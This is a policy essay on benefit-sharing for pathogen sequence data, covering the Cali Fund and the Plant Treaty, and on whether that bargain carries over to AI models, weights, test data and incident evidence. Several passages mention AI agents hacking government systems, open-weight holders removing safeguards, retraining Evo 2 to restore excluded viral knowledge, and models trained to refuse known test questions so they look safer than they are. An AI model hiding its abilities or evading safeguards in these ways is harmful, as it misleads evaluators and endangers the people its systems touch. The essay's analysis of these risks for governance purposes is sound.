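The consent rules in the 1992 biodiversity treaty give a government leverage only while companies need a physical sample. *Sharing Pathogen Sequence Data for Global Scientific Research under the Nagoya Protocol*, by Reichman, Ribeiro and colleagues, retells a case, first described by Third World Network, in which a company developed an Ebola treatment without one. A German institute put the sequence of a virus collected in Guinea in 2014 into GenBank, a public American database. Regeneron, an American drug company, downloaded the sequence, synthesised the genetic material and developed its treatment. To get the virus itself from the institute, Regeneron would have had to sign a contract requiring it to negotiate a share of the benefits. The company supplied the drug for a trial in the Democratic Republic of the Congo during a later outbreak, but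 Guinea had no contract entitling it to any.

Researchers also rarely use one sequence alone. A chemist who wants an enzyme for a cold-water detergent might compare 5,000 related sequences to see which parts never vary, then combine features from 40 of them, collected in 15 countries. Nobody could say what share of the detergent came from any one country. Strobeyko's *When science meets sovereignty* cites European users who reported spending €500 to €10,000 and up to 500 hours of staff time on a single negotiation over samples. At the upper figures, negotiating with all 15 governments would take €150,000 and 7,500 hours before the chemist knew whether her enzyme worked.

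Some countries have extended their national laws to cover sequence data, or added terms about the data to the contract for the sample. But a contract binds only the people who sign it, so it doesn't cover others who download the sequence from a public database.

Reichman and colleagues cite research showing that the United States and China are the main users of the big public databases and also the main suppliers of sequences to them. The dispute is therefore not simply between poor countries that provide sequences and rich countries that use them.

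### Three sets of database rules

GenBank is one of three databases, in the United States, Europe and Japan, that exchange their contents. Anyone can download from them anonymously. They record 34 million downloads a year, according to Asianet Newsable's *Global Biodiversity Fund Still Awaits Corporate Payments Years After Countries Agreed* (2026), but only 16% of their sequences come with a country of origin. A government therefore often cannot tell which sequences came from its territory, let alone who used them.

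Open access lets researchers start work at once, but it may make some laboratories slower to upload, for fear that a better-equipped team will publish an analysis of their data first. Scientists founded GISAID in 2008 partly to address this fear, after disputes over bird flu data that involved Indonesia. Its users register by name and promise to credit the laboratories that supplied the data and to try to work with them. They must not pass the data to anyone without an account. These terms probably encouraged sharing during the COVID-19 pandemic, when laboratories uploaded millions of coronavirus genomes to GISAID. But they do not require companies to pay when they use the data to develop products.

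Registration also lets a database's operators shut users out. In March 2023 scientists found sequences in GISAID from swabs that Chinese researchers had taken at the Wuhan market linked to early COVID-19 cases. After the scientists analysed the sequences, GISAID temporarily suspended their access, alleging that they had broken its terms, which they denied. An investigation in *Science* the following month raised questions about who governed GISAID and how it made such decisions. Governments that want registration in the pandemic treaty's system would need to agree on who can close an account and how a user can appeal.

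Pathoplexus, which scientists launched in 2024, offers a compromise. A laboratory can release a sequence without restrictions or limit its use for up to a year, after which it becomes fully open. While the limit applies, others can see and analyse the sequence, but they need the laboratory's agreement to publish work that focuses on it.

| Database | Who can get the data | Speed | Traceability |
|---|---|---|---|
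| GenBank | Anyone, anonymously | Immediate use, but some laboratories may upload late | Origin often missing; users unknown |
| GISAID | Registered users who accept its terms | Earlier uploads, but users need an account and cannot repost data | Shows who has an account, but not what they develop |
| Pathoplexus | Anyone who accepts its terms | Immediate use, but some publications may have to wait up to a year | Good record of the submitter; little record of commercial use |

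None of these databases can show that a given sequence contributed to a product. The federated access that African governments propose for pathogens would record who analysed what, but not what researchers did with the results in their own laboratories.

### The Cali Fund

Members of the Convention on Biological Diversity accepted in 2022 that tracking and tracing genetic sequences was "not practical". In November 2024, in Cali, Colombia, they adopted rules for a fund that does not try to track them. Under the Convention's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources* (2024), a company should pay if it uses sequence data directly or indirectly, belongs to a sector that benefits from the data and is large enough. The sectors include pharmaceuticals, food supplements, cosmetics, plant and animal breeding, biotechnology and laboratory equipment.

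A company is large enough if it exceeds two of three thresholds, averaged over three years: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit. It should pay 1% of its profit or 0.1% of its revenue each year. According to Covington's *New global biodiversity fund seeks 1 billion from agri biotech cosmetics pharma* (2024), the chairs of the talks had proposed ranges of 1–2% of profit and 0.1–0.2% of revenue, and opponents negotiated them down to the lower figures. Public databases, universities and public research institutes do not have to pay, and neither do companies that are in the listed sectors but don't use sequence data.

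For a company with $1 billion in revenue and $100 million in profit, both formulas give $1 million, but only because its profit is exactly 10% of its revenue, as the other cases in the table show.

| Revenue | Profit | 1% of profit | 0.1% of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $100 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| $1 billion | $250 million | $2.5 million | $1 million |
| $1 billion | $20 million | $200,000 | $1 million |
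| $1 billion | None | Nothing | $1 million |

Governments did not specify who chooses the formula. If the company does, it will never pay more than 0.1% of revenue, and a biotechnology firm that has yet to make a profit will pay nothing. The choice matters a lot for large drug companies. Zero Carbon Analytics, a research group, calculated that the 15 largest could have paid a combined $756 million on their 2025 results, according to UA.News' *Cali Fund receives $7,085 against $1bn target*. Their combined profits were about $161 billion, so 1% of profit would have been $1.6 billion, and the $756 million must be based mostly on revenue.

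Covington's lawyers also found it unclear whether the rates apply to a whole company or only to products that used sequence data. The treaty's secretariat has since said they apply to the whole company. If only 5% of the example company's revenue came from such products, this interpretation would raise its bill from $50,000 to $1 million.

The money is meant for conservation, research and training in developing countries. A formula will divide it among governments according to their biodiversity, their needs and, where known, the origin of the sequences in the databases. Origin is a poor guide, because a country with many sequencing laboratories will have more sequences on record than a forested country with few laboratories. At least half of the fund should support indigenous peoples and local communities, though only "where appropriate" and subject to national law.

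None of this is binding. The text uses "should" for companies' payments and only invites governments to encourage them. Strobeyko notes that decisions of the treaty's conference do not bind states under international law and that this one has no means of enforcement. Many of the largest companies are also headquartered in the United States, which has not joined the treaty.

### Does an AI company owe anything?

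The last sector on the list is information, scientific and technical services related to sequence data, "including artificial intelligence". This covers only AI services connected with sequence data, though press summaries such as El Espectador's *COP17* sometimes shorten it to AI in general. It clearly includes a company that trains a model on public sequences and sells it for designing proteins.

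A developer of general-purpose models is a harder case. Drug companies may use the developer's chatbot to interpret sequences, and its training data may include some, so the developer could be benefiting "indirectly", a word that governments left undefined. With $20 billion in revenue, it would owe $20 million under the revenue formula, or nothing if it made a loss and chose the profit formula. A broad definition of sequence data would bring in more AI companies. In 2020 an expert group described three possible scopes. The narrowest covered only DNA and RNA, the next added proteins, and the broadest added other molecules.

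AI also strengthens the case for charging by sector. A model trained on millions of sequences can generate a new one that matches none of them, so no particular country has an obvious claim to it. Under the Cali Fund, a company owes the same amount whichever sequences its model was trained on, so no country has to establish a claim. The first company to pay was TierraViva AI, a British firm, which gave $1,000 in 2025.

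### Five small payments

When the treaty's next conference opened in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026, two other small firms besides TierraViva AI had paid into the fund. Prozomix of Britain had paid $5,000 and E-BIOM of Belgium $1,085, according to The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?*. Asianet Newsable puts the total at $10,588 from five companies by 10 November. One payment from the example company would be 94 times that total.

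The treaty's officials had hoped for about $1 billion a year. A study from the London School of Economics identified 21,690 companies in 100 countries that could contribute $3.65 billion a year at the suggested rates. The estimate falls to $929 million after allowing for uneven participation and use. Even that would have been ambitious for a new voluntary fund, and the fund had been open for less than two years. But no large drug, seed or biotechnology company had paid anything, so time alone seems unlikely to make up the shortfall.

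Drug companies object that not every medicine depends on sequence data and that the fund overlaps with existing laws. The first objection has some force, because a single product can cause a company's whole revenue to be counted. On the second, a company that pays into the fund gets a certificate excusing it from further payments under the fund for that year, but national laws still apply. Brazil, for instance, has a 2015 law that can require 1% of net revenue from a product based on its genetic heritage, so a company could have to pay both the fund and Brazil for the same product. The decision encourages governments to align their laws with the fund but does not require them to.

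Another possibility is to charge only for products that used sequence data. The secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity reported in a June 2026 note for governments, *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, that several respondents thought this would require some kind of tracing, which governments had already rejected as impractical. Companies could instead declare which products qualify, with auditors checking a sample, but "indirect" use would be hard to audit. Most respondents to a separate question opposed a new database run under the treaty because of its cost and complexity. A study for the secretariat found that it would be easier to improve the records in existing databases.

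Governments were supposed to set the thresholds and rates in Yerevan. They reaffirmed 1% of profit or 0.1% of revenue as a recommendation, according to *Cop17*, a Swedish report on the meeting in Miljö & Utveckling. They postponed many of the other decisions to the next conference, in Quito in 2028, which gives companies that wanted to wait for clear rules a reason to wait two more years. *The World Promised to Halt Biodiversity Loss By 2030*, an allAfrica article by University College London researchers, lists the points in dispute: who counts as a user, whether only large companies should pay and how to prevent double charging.

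### The Plant Treaty's longer record

Plant breeders have been subject to a binding payment rule for much longer. The International Treaty on Plant Genetic Resources for Food and Agriculture (the Plant Treaty) took effect in 2004 and covers 64 food and forage crops, including wheat, rice and maize. A breeder who wants seed from a participating gene bank accepts a standard contract instead of negotiating with the country where the seed originated. Gene banks have sent out millions of samples under this contract.

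Under the contract, a breeder must pay if it sells a variety that contains material from the system and prevents others from using that variety for further breeding, usually with a patent. The rate is 1.1% of sales less a 30% deduction, or 0.77%, which comes to $77,000 on annual seed sales of $10 million. If other breeders may use the variety freely, payment is voluntary. A breeder can instead choose to pay 0.5% of all its sales of that crop for ten years, whether or not each variety contains the material.

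Users have paid very little into the treaty's fund. The first sizeable payment came only in 2018, when a Dutch vegetable-seed company paid about $119,000, and by the early 2020s user payments seem to have totalled well under $1 million. Governments supplied nearly all the tens of millions of dollars that the fund gave to farming projects. Norway linked its contribution to its national seed sales, so the amount did not depend on tracing any particular variety.

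Part of the reason is that a new variety often takes ten years or more to breed. The rule also makes payment easy to avoid. Many countries protect new varieties with breeders' rights, which leave other breeders free to use them, so no payment is due. Companies can also work from their own collections or from seed acquired before the treaty. With sequence data, a breeder can also avoid payment by reading a useful gene in a database and editing it into a plant without ordering the seed.

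Governments began trying to reform the system in 2013. Under the main proposal, a company would subscribe by paying a small percentage of all its seed sales for access to everything in the system. Many governments also wanted the system to cover more crops. Talks collapsed in Rome in November 2019 over payment rates and sequence data. Negotiators resumed work in 2022 and took a new package to Lima in November 2025, but governments appear to have left without adopting it.

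### Payment without tracing

A fund that doesn't trace sequences to their country of origin saves users and governments a great deal of work. The detergent chemist would not need 15 contracts, and her company would gain nothing by choosing sequences from countries with lenient terms. Scientists could go on using open databases. A country could also receive money for protecting a forest even if nobody had recorded which sequences came from it. But an individual country earns little or nothing extra by sharing a new sequence, which would matter more for an outbreak than for a plant that scientists sequenced years ago.

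The lack of tracing probably does not explain why the Cali Fund stayed empty. WHO has collected most of the influenza companies' annual contributions without linking them to particular viruses. But those companies are few and need WHO's laboratory network. The Cali Fund has thousands of possible contributors and can withhold nothing from those that don't pay, because the sequences are already public. The Plant Treaty had enforceable contracts but raised little money because few sales met its conditions for payment.

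Without enforcement, a company that pays $1 million puts itself at a $1 million disadvantage to competitors that don't pay. Juliette Landry of IDDRI, a French think tank, told The Straits Times that companies may well ask why they should contribute when their competitors do not. Governments could remove this disadvantage by requiring every large company in a listed sector to pay to sell in their markets, much as delinking would do for pandemic vaccines. The European Union could require most of the largest drug companies, including American ones, to pay. But Pakhi Das, a policy adviser at the conservation group Plant-for-the-Planet, said in October that no country had a law encouraging payment or was discussing one.

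## Where does the pathogen comparison fit AI, and where does it fail?

The Cali Fund has nothing to withhold from companies that don't pay, whereas AI developers can refuse almost anyone access to their best models. A country that wants to copy the influenza bargain for AI therefore starts from a very different position. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) suggested in a footnote that the biodiversity agreements resemble a deal in which poorer countries provide genetic resources and biosafety in return for benefits. He thought a similar deal might be possible for AI, because developers train models on a common stock of data and misuse in a poor country could threaten rich ones. He left open what bargaining power the poorer countries would have.

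### Who gives and who asks

When a new bird flu appears in Vietnam, other countries need samples for early warning and vaccine development, according to the National Academies' *Countering the Pandemic Threat Through Global Coordination on Vaccines* (2022). Vietnam provides the samples and asks for vaccines in return, but it may not get them. Health Policy Watch's *An equitable pandemic agreement is a global public good* makes this complaint about the COVID-19 pandemic.

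With AI, the restricted resource is the model itself. A developer doesn't need a sample from Vietnam to build a frontier model, and once the model exists, the developer or its government decides who may use it. To gain access, Vietnam has to offer something else, which could be an input, access to its market, restraint or evidence.

A country's market is worth less to frontier companies than its population suggests. Leicht argues in *A roadmap for AI middle powers* that these companies may not find it worthwhile to offer their full range of products in a country with no profitable sector that uses AI. A country can also offer restraint, which means promising not to do something harmful, such as removing the safeguards from a hosted model or renting chips to companies the producer state wants to exclude. Malaysia has more restraint to offer than Malawi because it has data centres. Bargaining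 this way is awkward because it rewards countries for first acquiring the means to cause trouble.

The reversal also changes who suffers when talks fail. While Indonesia withheld its H5N1 samples, foreign laboratories could not study the strains circulating there. If Vietnam rejected an AI agreement, the developer would still have its model, but Vietnam would not have access to it.

Even a country that holds the resource can get poor terms. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, 2026) criticises health agreements that the United States has signed with African countries. The agreements offer health funding and require the countries to share pathogens and data, but contain no concrete commitment on access to the resulting medical products. A government that depends on that funding can hardly refuse to send a virus, and one that depends on American chips would have similar trouble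 withholding its minerals.

### Property by property

"AI" covers several assets that behave differently, so the table compares pathogens with three of them.

| Property | Pathogens | Model weights | Managed access | Test data and incident evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who provides it, and who makes the product? | A country with an outbreak provides; vaccine makers, often abroad, produce | The developer does both | The developer does both, if its government agrees | Developers, testers and victims provide; developers and software makers produce the fix |
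| What does a copy cost? | A laboratory has to grow a virus; a sequence costs almost nothing | Almost nothing | There is no copy, and each use takes computing time | Almost nothing |
| Can the provider take it back? | No | No, once others hold a copy | Yes, within hours | No |
| Does one user leave less for others? | Not of the virus, but of the vaccine | No | Yes, when chips are scarce | No, but tests wear out |
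| How fast does it lose value? | Often within days or weeks, as the virus spreads | Over months, as competitors catch up | Slowly, if the developer keeps updating the model | When models train on the test or someone repairs the flaw |
| Can anyone trace its use? | Samples, yes; public sequences, hardly | Hardly, after release | Yes, through the developer's logs | Only if recipients cooperate |
| Who owns it? | States claim sovereign rights | A company | A company | A company, a tester or the victim |
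| Does access create danger? | Samples can escape; some data could help design worse viruses | Yes, holders can remove safeguards | Some, but the developer can intervene | Sometimes, if it reveals ways round safeguards |

An agreement between governments is harder for AI than for viruses because companies own the models. Vietnam's health ministry can promise to send a virus because the state controls it. The US government can allow Anthropic to serve Vietnam, but to promise access itself, it would have to buy that access, pass a law or persuade the company to sign an agreement. WHO faced a similar problem with vaccines, so the influenza system relies on contracts with manufacturers.

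### Released weights

Once released, a model's weights behave like a pathogen's sequence data. The first COVID-19 vaccines went into production 66 days after a Chinese scientist posted the virus's sequence online, according to Health Policy Watch. That one upload gave every manufacturer what it needed, and nobody could have recalled it. Weights are larger but still easy to copy. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive and can be sent over a one-gigabit connection in a little over two hours.

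Unreleased weights are much easier to keep exclusive than a virus. An influenza strain found in Vietnam may turn up in Thailand a week later, but a competitor can match Mythos 5 only by stealing its weights or training a comparable model, so the developer's monopoly usually lasts for months. The monopoly's value depends on the "frontier premium", Winter-Levy's (2026) term in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* for the gap between the best systems and open or cheap alternatives. If the gap is small, a country that Washington denies access can download a model that is nearly as good.

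Weights also differ from a pathogen's sequence in that anyone with enough chips can use them as a finished product, whereas a sequence is only a starting point for a vaccine. Hindustan Times' *Two sides to China's open AI proposal* compares using closed models to renting and using open weights to owning, and says owners face higher infrastructure costs. It reports that President Xi proposed pooled computing power and shared models to the BRICS+ countries. Pooling could spread those costs, but it would not settle who controls the shared machines. Members could still keep any weights they had already copied to their own machines.

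A developer could take a middle course between secrecy and public release by placing copies with licensed organisations abroad. Belfield compares this to an enrichment plant that sends uranium to power stations, where inspectors make sure nobody diverts it. The comparison helps with choosing who may hold a copy but much less with checking on them afterwards. Inspectors can detect missing uranium by weighing what is there, but that kind of check doesn't work for a model, because copying it leaves the original in place.

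### Dangerous combinations

Pathogen data can also be dangerous when used to train AI. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) collects early evidence from two biological models. ESM3, which generates proteins, did noticeably worse on tests involving viruses when its developers left viral proteins out of its training data. The developers of Evo 2, a model of genomes, excluded viruses that infect complex organisms from its training data, and the model predicted poorly which changes to a human virus would leave the virus viable.

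Evo 2's weights are open, so other researchers were then able to train it further on viruses that infect humans. It became better at predicting unseen sequences of such viruses and at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity. So even if a developer leaves dangerous knowledge out of an open model, someone with the right data can put some of it back.

Bloomfield and colleagues conclude from this that developers could release biological models with less worry if laboratories controlled the small share of data that matters most. But a country that shares detailed experiments on a virus would then need to consider who might train a model on them, as well as who might use them to make a vaccine. The evidence is preliminary, and some models can predict from sequences alone how well a virus will spread. If larger models don't need the experimental data, restricting it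 would achieve less.

### Managed access

Managed access to an AI model is more like a supply of vaccine doses than a virus, because each request uses chip time that could serve another user. American officials gave this scarcity as a reason to block more companies from getting access to Mythos, much as governments keep early vaccine doses for their own people.

The percentage rule in the influenza contracts could work for AI access. If a developer had capacity for 1,000 organisations and 3,000 wanted access, a 10% reservation would set aside 100 places for countries without frontier developers. However, unlike the antiviral drugs that WHO can stockpile, unused computing time cannot be saved for an emergency, so an agency without trained staff would waste much of its share.

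A country also keeps the doses it has received, but it can lose access to a model in an afternoon. Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, asks "Are your factories going to still run?" in The Economist's *How to make AI safe—and free of America and China*. Mensch sells a European alternative, so he has reason to stress the danger, but the June order made his question a fair one. The Economist recommends local data centres as insurance, because they make it more credible that a country could switch to open-weight models. Switching would still take work, since a factory that had built its software around one model would have to test the replacement before using it on the production line.

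In one respect, managed access is much better suited to a bargain than pathogens are. The developer's servers record who used what and when, so an agreement could tie fees or safety duties to actual use. Those records may also contain a foreign ministry's unpublished plans or a list of faults in its computers, which the ministry might not want an American company to keep.

### Test data

An AI test can lose its value when other people see it, whereas a virus does not change because more laboratories study it. Suppose a model can answer 60% of the questions on a 200-question test. If 50 of the questions and their answers are in its training data, it may recite all 50 answers. It would then get about 90 of the other 150 right and score 140, or 70%, without being any more capable. A test for dangerous abilities can instead understate a model's abilities, because a developer that has seen the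 questions can train the model to refuse those in particular, making it look safer than it is.

A country with a good private test in, say, Yoruba has reason to protect it. Storing the questions domestically is not enough, because querying a hosted model sends them to the developer's servers. The country would need the developer to promise not to keep the questions or train on them. Special hardware that hides the questions even from the people running the machines might help, though Bloomfield and colleagues note that it is costly and not widely available to academic researchers.

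*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) sorts the institutes' information into what they should share by default, what they should judge case by case, and what requires a strong, trusting relationship. It warns that sharing could leak capabilities and damage relations with industry. The risk to industry relations has little parallel in influenza, because a country with an outbreak needs no company's permission to collect the next virus. An AI institute that annoys a developer by sharing too freely may not get access to the developer's next model.

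*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, sorts goods by whether people can share them without loss and whether an owner can exclude anyone. By these criteria, managed access to a model is a private good when computing time is scarce, like an oil reserve. An unpublished test result is a club good, like a paywalled academic journal, because members can share it without loss but outsiders cannot read it. A published warning is a public good. A percentage rule therefore makes sense for computing time, which has to be divided, but not for a warning, which every state can use in full.

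### Incident evidence as the counterpart of a sample

The closest match to a virus sample is evidence of an AI incident. Suppose an AI agent breaks into Kenya's tax office through a flaw in accounting software that 40 countries use. Kenya's server may hold the commands the agent ran and a record of the files it took. The other 39 governments would need that information quickly, and Kenya may be the only one that has it. If the agent used an open-weight model running on a private machine, the model's developer would have no logs, and Kenya's position would be much like Indonesia's in 2007.

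Small incidents matter as well as large ones. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) treats kinds of AI harm somewhat like diseases, which can move from common and uncontrolled to rare and controlled. It notes that every serious incident may follow milder ones. Kenya might notice an AI agent probing a website weeks before another agent hacks a bank in Ghana, much as a clinic may see the first mild cases of a new infection.

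The most important limit of the comparison is that the developer usually holds the evidence. A virus carries its whole genome, so an Indonesian sample gave a vaccine maker most of what it needed. The traces on Kenya's server would not necessarily show which model was responsible, what somebody had asked it to do, or whether it had entered other systems. In the Medicare case, OpenAI found the breach in its own records, and the Australian agency learned of it by email. Researchers also need to know how widely a system is used to judge how dangerous it is. Ten break-ins are a much higher rate if 1,000 agents were running than if a million were, and normally the developer also has the number of agents running.

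Proposals for incident reporting tend to rely on the AI provider for information. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) describes a rapid response that begins when the provider discovers an incident and notifies the government. It draws on fields where the operator has the information. American laboratories must tell the National Institutes of Health within 24 hours if an organism escapes containment, and nuclear plants must report incidents within one to 24 hours, depending on severity. The law requires these reports, and laboratories are not paid for making them.

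The law on AI incidents is still patchy. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examines 27 working provisions on serious incidents and finds that many set no deadline and that the rest are hard to compare. Under the EU's code of practice, a near miss triggers a duty only if the provider has reasonable grounds to think it has materially undermined the case for accepting the model's risks. The company that nearly caused the harm is therefore the first to judge whether regulators should be told.

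Kenya would also be unwise to bargain with its evidence, as Indonesia did with its viruses. If it kept the logs until somebody offered better access to a model, the flaw would stay open in 39 other countries and perhaps in other Kenyan ministries. The developer might also fix the flaw from its own records in the meantime, leaving Kenya with nothing to trade. A mutual duty to share fits better, because each side has only part of the record. Kenya can supply the times and commands, and the developer can match them to an account, a task and any other targets.

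Such an exchange could still involve money. Preserving a damaged server and working out what happened takes skilled people, and most of the benefits go to others, which Blomquist and colleagues describe as the usual reason why countries and companies invest too little in safety. Other governments could pay for Kenya's investigators without buying the evidence, so Kenya would have no reason to hold it back for a higher price.

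### National languages and public data

Belfield compares training data to genetic resources, which seems to be a second way the pathogen comparison fits AI. A developer collects Kenyan newspapers, parliamentary debates and song lyrics from the web, trains a model on them and sells it back to Kenyans. Campos and Sylvester, two scientists from Brazil and Namibia, make a similar complaint in *Open access or open extraction?*. They describe how a nurse, a public laboratory and a team of analysts, working on a tight public budget, produced a viral genome that Brazil uploaded within hours. No system recorded who downloaded it or which products it helped to make.

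The grievance is reasonable, but it gives Kenya little to bargain with. Tracing a genetic sequence's contribution to one product is hard, and tracing a text's contribution to a language model is harder because the model blends text from millions of sources. Bloomfield and colleagues discuss hiding identifying marks in genetic data, but such marks are hard to preserve when people edit the data. A mark in a newspaper archive would have a similar problem, since developers routinely clean and rearrange text before training. And if Kenya took its parliamentary record offline, every developer that had already collected it would still have a copy.

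A proportional payment would also be tiny for languages that supply little of the training text. Suppose a developer with $20 billion in revenue paid 1% of it, or $200 million, to the owners of that text. If a language supplied 0.01% of the text, the owners of its share would receive $20,000 in total, while most of the money would go to the owners of English text.

Unpublished recordings give their holder more leverage, because the holder can still refuse to share them. But if a developer goes without them, its model will work somewhat less well in one language, which hurts the people who speak it. Kenya would probably do better to ask for a model that works well in Swahili, and the right to test it, than to ask for a fee.

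Duties could also apply after access. Strobeyko proposes that the rules for pathogen sequences should apply when someone publishes, seeks a patent or sells a product, while standard contracts continue to govern physical samples. The equivalent for AI would be a duty on any company that sells a general-purpose model in Kenya, wherever it got its training text. Kenya would not have to trace the text, but its leverage would then come from its market rather than its language.

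### One-time and renewing leverage

The holder of a pathogen sample can bargain over it only once, whereas a chip supplier can bargain repeatedly because a developer that bought chips this year will want more next year.

| What a country offers | When its leverage ends |
|---|---|
| A virus sample | When it ships the sample, or another country finds the same strain |
| Unpublished recordings | When a developer has copied them |
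| Incident evidence | When others have it, or someone repairs the flaw |
| Lithography machines | When the buyer no longer needs new machines, parts or servicing |
| Chips and memory | When the buyer has another supplier |
| A market | When customers stop paying or leave |
| Restraint | When the country can no longer do the thing it promised not to do |

The difference matters most after the deal is made. Suppose a country's chips are worth 25 a year to a developer, and the access it gives in return costs the developer 10. If the developer cuts off access after receiving this year's chips, it saves 10. But if the country then stops supplying chips, the developer loses a net 15 in every later year, so it is worse off by the end of the second year. If the country had instead provided an archive of recordings that the developer has already copied, cutting off access would save the developer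 10 every year and harm only its reputation.

Influenza viruses fall somewhere in between. Each sample gives its holder only one chance to bargain, but the viruses keep changing, so vaccine makers always need new samples. That partly explains why the vaccine makers keep paying for WHO's laboratory network. A pathogen that caused one pandemic and then changed little would give the countries that supplied it much less leverage.

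Managed access also has to be renewed, which favours the producer. Trading a continuing supply of chips for access can be fairly stable, because each side can stop if the other does. An outsider that trades a one-time asset for access risks losing the access after giving up the asset. If the producer hands over weights in return for a yearly supply of chips, the producer bears the risk, because the outsider could keep the weights and stop sending chips.

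Few countries have anything that gives them as much bargaining power as chips. Belfield noted in 2024 that many steps in the AI supply chain had only one to three companies, compared with six to 59 manufacturers for each item that nuclear exporters control. This makes those few companies, and the governments that license them, hard to bypass. Chatham House advises middle powers with existing industrial strengths to aim for dominance in one segment. Winter-Levy considers such chokepoints useful in almost every future, and most useful in those where AI most threatens a country's economic and political standing. But one of the successful investments cited in Winter-Levy's article, Taiwan's in semiconductors, dates from the early 1980s. Sierra Leone cannot build a dominant position in time for the next model, so it would need to bargain alongside countries that have something developers continue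 to need.

### Which lessons carry over

Signing contracts in advance makes at least as much sense for AI as for influenza. A developer could promise a share of defensive access before it trains a model, when nobody knows how powerful the model will be or which governments will be desperate for it. Once the model has started finding flaws in classified systems, claimants compete for every place on the access list. However, a company's promise is worth little if its government can forbid delivery, a weakness that is untested in the influenza contracts but has already appeared with AI. The producer state would therefore have to accept the commitment as well.

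Standard terms would save time in an emergency. *Access and benefit sharing* (2025) observes that ownership claims give countries a reason to withhold a pathogen until they have a deal, and that deals between one provider and one user are slow. If 50 governments each negotiated with five AI developers, they would need 250 contracts, whereas one standard text would need only 55 signatures. The text could settle beforehand who may read an incident report, so that governments and developers would not be arguing about confidentiality while an AI agent still had access to, say, a tax office's systems.

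Analysing data where it is stored, as African governments propose in their federated model, may suit AI logs better than viruses. A viral sequence is so short that a useful answer gives most of it away, whereas a useful answer from a developer's enormous logs can reveal very little of them. Kenya's investigators could send OpenAI a search for the commands they had found and learn that the same pattern appeared in three other countries, without seeing anything else. English health researchers already do this through OpenSAFELY, where approved users send their code to patient records and only checked results leave. But Kenya could not easily confirm that the developer had searched all of its logs. An outside auditor would have to check that, and audit records work only if every tool and storage system feeds into them. Bloomfield and colleagues say organisations often resist this because of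 the work involved.

Countries that report incidents will also need protection. allAfrica's *Africa Should Protect the Value of Its Pathogen Data* says that South Africa got only "blowback" for announcing Omicron. A government that reports a break-in by an AI agent would reveal a weakness, and might fear that investors would leave or that a nervous developer would suspend the country's access. India has begun to address this problem domestically. Its AI guidelines provide for a national incident database where reports carry no threat of penalty, and a separate proposal for its financial sector recommends tolerance for firms that disclose early and in good faith. Between states, the equivalent would be a producer's promise not to restrict a country's access because it reported an incident. The promise should not excuse whoever caused the harm, and a developer that reports a break-in by its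 own agent would still owe the victim for the damage.

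## Has sharing technology bought safety commitments in other fields?

Governments have twice made worldwide agreements that offer poorer countries technology or money in return for restraint. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) promises help with civil nuclear technology to states that give up nuclear weapons. The Montreal Protocol gives developing countries money to stop using chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and it has almost eliminated those chemicals. The NPT is harder to judge because few countries have built nuclear weapons since it took effect in 1970, but civil nuclear help brought some countries closer to building them.

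### What the nuclear treaty exchanges

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other member promises to accept inspections and not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, the five promise to negotiate on disarmament, and Article IV confirms an "inalienable right" to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. Members that can help others develop nuclear energy for these purposes should do so, with particular regard for developing countries. But Article IV sets no amounts or deadlines, so it doesn't entitle a country that has renounced weapons to any specific help, such as a power station.

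Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, notes that the Non-Proliferation Treaty's right to peaceful nuclear technology can extend to enrichment and reprocessing plants. Enrichment increases the share of uranium that splits easily, by a little for reactor fuel and by much more for a bomb. Reprocessing separates plutonium from used fuel, and plutonium can also be used in reactor fuel or a bomb. A member could therefore build most of what it needs for a weapon while obeying the treaty, then leave with three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

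The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, runs both the inspections and an aid programme. Brown's *Controlling the 'Absolute Weapon'* explains that the agency's safeguards check that countries are not misusing civil facilities and can account for their nuclear material. Operators keep accounts, and inspectors check them using their own measurements, seals and cameras. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. At a large reprocessing plant that handles 8,000 kilograms a year, a measurement error of 1% is 80 kilograms, or ten bombs' worth, so inspectors can't rely on weighing alone.

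Secret sites are a bigger problem. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed Iraq's hidden weapons programme, the IAEA wrote an Additional Protocol that gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it. Roberts, in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows*, doubts that the system can react quickly enough once a country diverts material. He also argues that the agency has never settled whether its first priority is promoting nuclear power, preventing diversion or improving safety.

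The International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) aid programme, called technical cooperation, provides experts, training and equipment. Many of its projects involve cancer treatment, crops or water, and some involve reactors and fuel. The aid is only loosely a reward for giving up nuclear weapons, because IAEA members can receive it without joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India and Pakistan have not joined the treaty, and both have received aid.

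### India's reactor and the test of 1974

In 1955 Canada agreed to build a 40-megawatt research reactor in India, later known as CIRUS. India promised to use the reactor and its nuclear material only for peaceful purposes (Carnegie Endowment, 2006). Canada supplied half of the first uranium fuel, and the United States supplied the other half and the heavy water that the reactor needed to run. The IAEA did not yet exist, and the agreement gave no outsider a right to inspect the reactor.

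A reactor of this kind turns some of its uranium into plutonium as it runs, and CIRUS could make roughly 9 kilograms a year. India built its own plant to separate the plutonium. On 18 May 1974 it set off a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert and called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion. The phrase sounded more plausible then than it does now, because American and Soviet engineers had studied using nuclear blasts to dig canals. Canada had warned India in 1971 that it did not accept that the promise of peaceful use allowed such explosions, but the original agreement had not defined "peaceful".

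India's test is evidence of how little a supplier can do after sharing a technology. Canada suspended nuclear cooperation within days and ended it in 1976, but India kept the plutonium and the trained staff, and it ran the CIRUS reactor until 2010. The test is poor evidence on whether NPT members keep their commitments, because India had never joined the treaty.

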